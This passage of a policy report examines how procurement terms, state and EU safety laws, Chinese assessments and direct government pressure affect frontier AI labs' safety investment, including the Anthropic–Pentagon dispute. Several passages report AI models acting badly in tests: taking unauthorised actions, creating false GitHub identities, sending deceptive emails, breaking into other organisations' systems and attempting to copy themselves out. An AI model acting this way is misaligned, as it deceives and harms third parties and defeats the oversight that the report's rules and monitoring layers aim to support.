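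A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), carries out a 2025 executive order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in every new order for a language model. Suppliers have to provide an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model or system card, which describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Agencies may also ask about training and evaluations, ExecutiveGov reports, but OMB told them not to demand a model's weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Frontier labs already publish most of these documents, so complying takes them very little extra work.

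A lab that refused the terms could lose the contract. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies should decide which requirements are material to eligibility and payment, and can terminate the contract of a supplier that won't correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the terms mandatory throughout the department, including at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. A politically neutral model could still have dangerous knowledge about how to build such weapons.

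The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has come closer to setting a safety condition. Its final clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main terms. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. They must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", and may suspend use of a model at any time.

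The seven-day notice gives a lab some reason to hesitate before loosening its safeguards. But suppliers must also report changes that make a model perform worse, so a new filter that blocked too many harmless questions might require the same notice. The right to test could matter more. If GSA had CAISI test each model for weapons capabilities, the clause would be a real check on dangerous capabilities, but GSA isn't required to do that. The right to suspend a model for any reason probably weakens the other incentives a little, because a supplier will spend less on satisfying a customer that may stop using its model anyway.

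The clause also overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A lab's usage policy is one of its safeguards against misuse, so the clause could weaken that protection. GSA's first draft posed a greater risk because it would have let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA backed away from that language in June. Because GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

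In January 2026 the Defense Department told its officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers couldn't forbid anything the law allows. Anthropic disputed this demand. A lab that accepts the wording may have to remove some refusals from the military version of its model. The wording doesn't limit how much alignment research the lab can do, but it also gives the lab no new reason to do more.

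### When a contract can move a lab's budget

A procurement condition can change what a lab spends only if the contract is worth more to the lab than the condition costs. Let V be the yearly value of the contract, m the part of each dollar left after the cost of serving the customer, and C the yearly cost of the condition. A lab that cares only about the money accepts when

m × V > C

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Figures reported by Sacra imply that the company's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of $44 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have equalled 4.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only about 0.5% of its revenue at the 2026 rate, because the company's other customers were buying so much more.

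Civilian agencies paid labs even less at first. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Claude cost agencies $1 per user until the end of October, and that Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. At $1 each, a million federal employees using Claude would have brought in $1 million. Labs presumably accepted such prices to win customers who would pay more later.

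Under its new agreement, Anthropic charges agencies for what they use, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. Suppose a million employees each use $50 worth of Claude a month at list price. The government would then pay $30 a month for each, or $360 million a year. Suppose also that Anthropic keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving them. The table compares this with the Pentagon agreement for three conditions.

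| Condition | Yearly cost to the lab | $200 million contract, leaving $80 million | $360 million contract, leaving $144 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over existing system cards and policies | Under $1 million | Accept | Accept |
| Raise safety's share of research compute by one percentage point | About $88 million | Refuse | Accept |
| Delay one major release by a month | About $147 million | Refuse | Refuse |

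The $88 million is 1% of a year's research compute at Anthropic, based on the more than $4.4 billion it cost in the first half of 2026. The cost of delay assumes that a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, or about $367 million a month, with the same 40% left over. Both estimates are rough, and a delay could cost far more if customers moved to a rival.

On these assumptions, a contract worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue would be enough to pay for a noticeable increase in its safety share, because safety is a small part of the lab's spending. But the current American conditions fall in the first row, so they leave most of the government's bargaining power unused.

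A much smaller contract could change a smaller lab's priorities. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent about $184 million on research compute, so one percentage point of that compute costs about $3.7 million a year. With the same 40% margin, a public contract of just over $9 million a year would cover that cost, compared with $220 million for Anthropic. A Chinese ministry could therefore change Z.ai's priorities with a contract too small to affect Anthropic's.

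The calculation leaves out some of what a contract is worth. A hospital may trust a model more because the government uses it, and a lab that refuses the terms may lose the customer to a rival. Refusal can also have consequences well beyond the lost sale. However, a condition that the lab already meets does not lead it to do anything more.

A deployment target increases V. American agencies will have more to withhold from a lab that refuses a safety condition if they give language models to every employee who could use one. But an agency that has rebuilt its work around a model can't easily stop using it. Wilkinson reports that agencies already had to cope with their dependence on promotional prices. The best time to attach a condition is probably before the agency depends on the product.

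### European and Chinese buyers

European public bodies can use a set of model contractual clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a lighter one is for other uses. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The clauses are voluntary, and public bodies can change them.

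These rules mostly bind the company that sells the finished system, which is often a software firm that rents a frontier lab's model. That firm might press the lab for better documentation or fewer errors. As in Tsoy's model, this pressure would cover harm to the customer and the people it serves. It would be less likely to cover other risks, since hardly any buyers of software for screening job applicants will ask for a test of biological-weapons capability.

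The Apply AI Strategy also encourages, but does not require, public bodies to "buy European", especially open-source AI. This preference includes no safety condition. It would move sales from American labs to companies like Mistral, so its effect on safety would depend on which of them spends more on safety.

In China, government agencies and state-owned enterprises are much larger customers relative to the size of the labs that serve them. The state-asset regulator has been urging the biggest state enterprises to adopt AI since 2024, before the AI Plus opinions set a national target. Companies often need to use approved components to sell to these buyers. A state testing centre publishes lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it considers "secure and reliable", and since late 2023 the government's purchasing standards for computers have required listed processors and operating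 systems. Separate cybersecurity certificates cover the networks a system runs on.

These lists mostly cover where a product comes from and how well it resists attack. Guidance from October 2025 on large models in government is a little more relevant to AI safety. It treats a model as an assistant to officials, warns about hallucinations, and tells agencies to keep state secrets out of models that aren't cleared for them. Neither the lists nor the guidance gives a lab a reason to study loss of control.

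A buyer can redirect a lab's engineers. Chinese procurement led Zhipu (now Z.ai) to adapt its models to domestic chips, which must have been expensive for a company with so little revenue. If ministries had insisted as strongly on tests for dangerous capabilities, Zhipu would probably have paid for those too.

### American laws on publishing a safety framework

A disclosure law applies to everything a lab does in a state, whether or not the state buys anything from it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws are now very similar. New York's legislators rewrote their act after passing it, and its section on safety frameworks uses the same language as California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

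The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control.

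The framework has to describe how the lab sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. But the lab chooses the thresholds and the safeguards, so it could probably comply by honestly describing a modest programme. The legislature notes that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so the requirement mainly adds paperwork for them. The additional safety work is likely to come from companies that had weaker frameworks or none.

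A lab that has published a framework must follow it. This increases the consequences of breaking a promise, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's law, which let it keep more ambitious goals in a voluntary document. Under New York's law, a lab can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore sets no minimum level of safety investment, though the published justifications should make it easier to see whether labs blame rivals, test results or politics.

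A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so the rule doesn't penalise the labs that test most. But a lab that barely monitors its models in ordinary use will find few incidents to report.

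The rules are also narrow in places. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. New York also left out the whistleblower protections that California included. These protections could matter a lot for safety spending, because outsiders learned only from people who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team that it hadn't received its promised compute.

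Large developers must give New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This could prompt labs that had looked closely only at models they planned to release to assess their other models too. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't compare them.

The fines are tiny for a large lab. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, amounts Anthropic earns in about 12 and 36 minutes at its 2026 rate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the earlier version had fines of $10 million and $30 million, and that California's stop at $1 million per violation. A lab that fails to register in New York owes $1,000 a day. These sums wouldn't persuade a large lab to delay a launch. The embarrassment might, and a listed company that lied in its framework could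 also face shareholder lawsuits for much larger amounts.

New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the law. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, when the governor also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

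The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". New York could try to use this power to make labs report safety's share of their compute and staff costs, which no lab publishes. Labs would probably argue that the figure is a trade secret, or that the legislature didn't intend the power to extend to such a requirement.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Outside evaluations take money and staff time, and they may reveal problems that are more expensive to fix, so the Illinois law is probably the most likely to increase safety investment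 at labs that already publish a framework.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. That is a reasonable argument against writing today's tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring labs to spend a set amount of time or money on whatever tests are current.

### The European code for the largest models

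Europe's rules for frontier models require more. The amended AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts only three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are probably low, because labs rarely publish how much compute they used.

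The Act describes the duties broadly, so the Commission had experts draft a Code of Practice to explain what labs should do. Its safety chapter covers cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Labs that sign must look for these risks, run evaluations and decide in advance which levels of risk they won't accept. They also need outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find qualified ones.

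The code also comes closer than any other rule here to regulating safety investment directly. A signatory's management must give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, money and computing power. The code suggests that 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations. "Enough" is vague, but an official at the AI Office could ask a lab how many researchers work on loss of control and whether it turned down their requests for chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team.

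Most leading Western labs signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Signing gives limited legal protection. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only a formal European standard gives a company a presumption of compliance, and the Commission hasn't yet requested one for general-purpose models.

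The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a lab that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $44 billion, 3% is about $1.3 billion, or 1,300 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Even a 10% chance of that fine would justify spending $88 million on another percentage point of safety compute, if the lab expected the spending to prevent the fine. The AI Office hasn't yet shown how strictly it will enforce the duties.

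One gap is in reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a lab's duty to report depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's list includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. If officials count only harm that has already happened, a lab might not have to report a model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a test environment. Researchers can probably learn more about loss of control from such near misses than from most accidents.

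### China's tests before release

Chinese rules can keep a model off the market. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public in mainland China. Losing permission to launch would hurt a lab that depends on domestic customers far more than any fine in New York. MiniMax has less to lose because it earns most of its revenue abroad.

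The assessment mostly covers content. The national standard lists 31 risks, including undermining state power, spreading discrimination and infringing copyright. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, so assessors can check that it does.

At ten minutes each, the 2,000 questions would take one person about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. Training the model to pass takes longer, and the lab has to keep the questions up to date. Some of this work goes toward safeguards against misuse, because the same filters and training methods can stop a model from explaining how to make explosives. But a lab could meet the standard by putting nearly all the effort into politically sensitive questions.

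The 31 risks do not include a model escaping its developer's control. A 2024 version of the requirements told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it did not require tests for any of these. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, while American legislators have started asking for risk assessments of internal use.

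China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. A single article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, monitoring risks and strengthening supervision. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the worst cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, but the AI article sets no specific duty that a lab could be fined for breaching. Like the plans, the article promotes both growth and safety without specifying how much a company should spend on either.

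| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers dangerous capabilities or loss of control? | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB terms on unbiased AI | In force for new contracts; expire in December 2027 | No | The contract |
| GSA clause | In force; formal rulemaking to follow | Only if the government chooses to test for them | Suspension or loss of the contract |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary for buyers | No | The sale |
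| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, largest models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Chinese registration and assessment | In force since August 2023 | Hardly | Permission to offer the service to the public |

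### Rules delayed or threatened for the sake of growth

The EU has already postponed part of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its supporters said it would simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness, so it looks like a clear case of growth policy weakening safety rules.

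The effect on frontier labs is much smaller, because the duties to test the largest models for catastrophic risks stayed in place. The Omnibus delays the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The European executives had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but they didn't get one. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, finds that legislators rolled back nothing already in force and added two new prohibitions. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that they also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers.

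Late technical standards contributed to the delay, along with concerns about competitiveness. The standards were meant to explain to companies how to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gave itself more time.

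The delay could still affect labs through their customers. A company that sells hiring software would have needed evidence by August 2026 that its system was accurate and robust, and would have asked the lab that supplies its model for help. It can now wait until the end of 2027. Labs have less incentive to work on reliability until then, though a public buyer can restore some of that incentive by including the model contract clauses in its agreement.

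The American federal government has also threatened state rules more directly than through the funding provision in the AI Action Plan. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome. CSIS points out that the administration's plan shares several goals with the state laws, including better evaluations and research on interpretability, and suggests that a federal law could borrow from the state laws.

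Illinois passed SB 315 and New York opened registration despite the order and the request. The possibility that Congress will override these laws may still weaken their effect. A lab can write a framework in a few weeks and discard it if that happens, but it will be more reluctant to hire a permanent team or sign a long contract with an outside evaluator.

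## Cases in which a government pressed a lab

Officials can also press a lab directly, without waiting for a rule to take effect. American officials did this several times in 2026, with different aims. In February they tried to cut Anthropic off from government business because it wouldn't drop two restrictions on military use. By June they were holding back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September they got six companies to sign a safety pledge.

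### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon had no complaint about Claude's performance. Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of what went wrong in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where she reconstructs the negotiations from emails and sworn statements.

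Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce them technically.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

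Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats imply conflicting views of Anthropic, as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

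Anthropic's weaker safety policy, version 3.0, took effect on the day of that meeting. The ultimatum can't have caused the change, because Karnofsky had been working on it for a year. In the same week, Anthropic gave up a general promise to pause but risked a great deal of business to keep two narrow restrictions, so its safety commitments did not all weaken together.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work that had nothing to do with the military. Agencies began to comply within hours.

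The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It had helped the company test Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The punishment may therefore have interrupted some safety work, though Lin's order doesn't describe which work stopped.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions under each in a separate court. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred enforcement. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

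| | District court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
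| Result | Measures struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

The courts disagreed partly because the legal definitions differed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about motive. Lin relied on a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation.

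Both readings could be partly right. The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want a supplier that imposed no restrictions, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose one. But it could do that without requiring contractors to stop buying Claude for unrelated work.

The appeals court's reasoning matters more for safety research than its finding on motive. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access a deployed model to switch it off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military will need new versions. The majority accepted that Anthropic means well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

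Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that the court pointed to times when Claude had declined government users' requests. Lin's order describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Applied alignment work consists mostly of training models to behave in certain ways. On the court's reading, training a model to refuse some tasks can support a supply chain designation, at least if the lab has also refused the Pentagon's terms.

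The ruling leaves a lab free to train its commercial models however it likes, and it doesn't affect research into how models work, which the Pentagon has good reason to want more of. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military can't evaluate them like hardware. If interpretability researchers could show that a new version contained no hidden behaviour, the government would lose much of its argument for distrusting the supplier.

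Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being labelled a national security threat. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

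### What the refusal cost

Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on Anthropic's revenue. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company puts the loss at billions of dollars. In the district court, though, Anthropic only forecast that, if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

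The losses Anthropic could document were smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. Lin's injunction came after only four weeks, too soon to test the forecast properly, although the designation under the 2018 law remained in place. Anthropic later told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

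Anthropic's total revenue can't settle the matter either, because it grew so fast in 2026 that the company could have lost $3 billion of sales without any visible dip.

The forecast still matters because a lab decides whether to refuse before it knows the actual cost. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the threatened loss for 2026 was 30 times what the contract could bring in that year. The last section compared a condition's cost with the value of the contract. That comparison badly understates the government's power when it can also scare off a lab's other customers.

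Rivals made the threat more credible. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his account isn't enough to establish how much OpenAI conceded. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

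The dispute could discourage some kinds of safety work more than others. Anthropic says it objected to autonomous weapons partly because of what it had learned from testing. A lab that had never examined how its model fails in such settings would have had less reason to object, and so less to lose. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for the restriction and the publicity, and nothing in the record suggests that it minded the tests. A lab could avoid the same treatment by running the tests, giving the military the results and letting it decide how to use the model. That would protect the research budget but weaken one of the safeguards that the research is meant to inform.

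### Officials ask for more testing

The government soon wanted Anthropic's help with a different model. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using the model around then. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

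In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models so that CAISI could evaluate the models' abilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The new agreements widened CAISI's access to frontier models, but they increased total testing only if the labs didn't cut their own tests in response.

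In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the government's later actions as a licensing system in practice. According to the analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

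Anthropic lost 19 days of sales from the two models. If a new model adds $367 million a month in revenue and 40% is left after costs, as the last section roughly assumed, Anthropic would have lost about $232 million in revenue and $93 million in profit. The true cost could be higher, since withdrawing a model hurts a customer who has already built a product on it more than a late launch would.

Devoting another percentage point of research compute to safety would cost Anthropic about $88 million a year. If that spending reliably prevented one such withdrawal a year, the company would roughly break even before counting any other benefit. In this case the government gave a lab a much stronger financial reason to satisfy a safety concern than New York's $1 million fine does.

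A lab can respond to that incentive only if it knows what will satisfy the officials. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models need review, and the process for deciding may be classified. The White House presented the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. Someone familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

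When the standard is secret, a lab may spend money on relations with officials, because it could learn more about what they want from a phone call than from another month of testing. The largest labs have an advantage here, since only a handful of companies took part in the discussions. Secrecy does make the tests harder to game, because a lab that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. The government therefore has a reason to hide the questions even if it publishes the risks and thresholds.

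The reported details of the framework could also affect how labs divide their time:

- A lab can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then examine what customers will get, but they may find a serious flaw when the lab has little time left to fix it.
- During the review, the lab's own employees may have limited access to the model. This could slow a lab that wants to use the model to build its successor. It could also cost safety researchers up to a month of testing unless the government exempts them.
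- The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A lab could avoid the review by publishing its weights, although a company with billions in sales to protect would hardly do that to save 30 days.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, says a safety rulebook can't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears a licensing regime more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Both objections could be correct, because when rules are secret, the public struggles to enforce them and officials can easily broaden them.

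Events after June gave the government more reason for caution. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded AI models taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary users were unlikely to see the same behaviour. It says the actions came from a few connected behaviours that it still doesn't fully understand. The labs will probably have to spend money investigating these findings, so government testing could crowd in safety work.

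### The White House Accord

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. President Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that takes up a single page apart from the signatures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

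1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

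The layers resemble the way banks manage risk, and they address a real weakness, which is that executives can dismiss safety warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had warned of safety problems months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore.

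Leading labs already do much of what is in the first layer. Signatories of the European code also need outside evaluators in many cases, so the third layer would probably add the most at Meta, which refused to sign. At the other labs, it might extend an auditor's work from testing a model to checking how the company manages risk.

None of this has to cost much. Hiring 20 people for the second layer at $1 million each would cost a lab $20 million a year, about 0.2% of what Anthropic spends on research compute. The companies set no minimum budget or staffing level and no danger threshold at which they would stop. They also accepted no limit on how fast they develop new models, so Gan's race model predicts that the Accord won't slow anyone down.

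Breaking the pledge carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for the measures to become law later. Until then, a lab can satisfy the Accord with a serious audit or a superficial one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

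### Pressure in China and Europe

No Chinese lab has fought its government in public as Anthropic did, so the Chinese evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. In the closest case, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The attempt reportedly delayed the release by months.

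The industrial plan convincingly explains the pressure in this case, because replacing foreign chips is one of China's main goals for the sector. The pressure slowed a frontier lab, though for reasons unrelated to safety. DeepSeek's researchers might have used the delay for more tests, but engineers trying to rescue a failing training run probably have less time for other work.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. It restored the service after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. The regulator had told OpenAI what changes it wanted, but these concerned privacy and children and gave the company no reason to study dangerous capabilities.

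European governments have also defended a national champion. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. They got only part of what they wanted, since the Act gives some relief to open-source models but imposes binding duties on the most capable ones. In July 2025 Mistral and other companies, concerned about competitiveness, asked for a pause, but those duties took effect the next month.

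### Growth, military need, politics or fear

The US government punished a lab for a safety restriction in February and held back models for safety reasons in June. The AI Action Plan was in force throughout, so it can't by itself explain the change.

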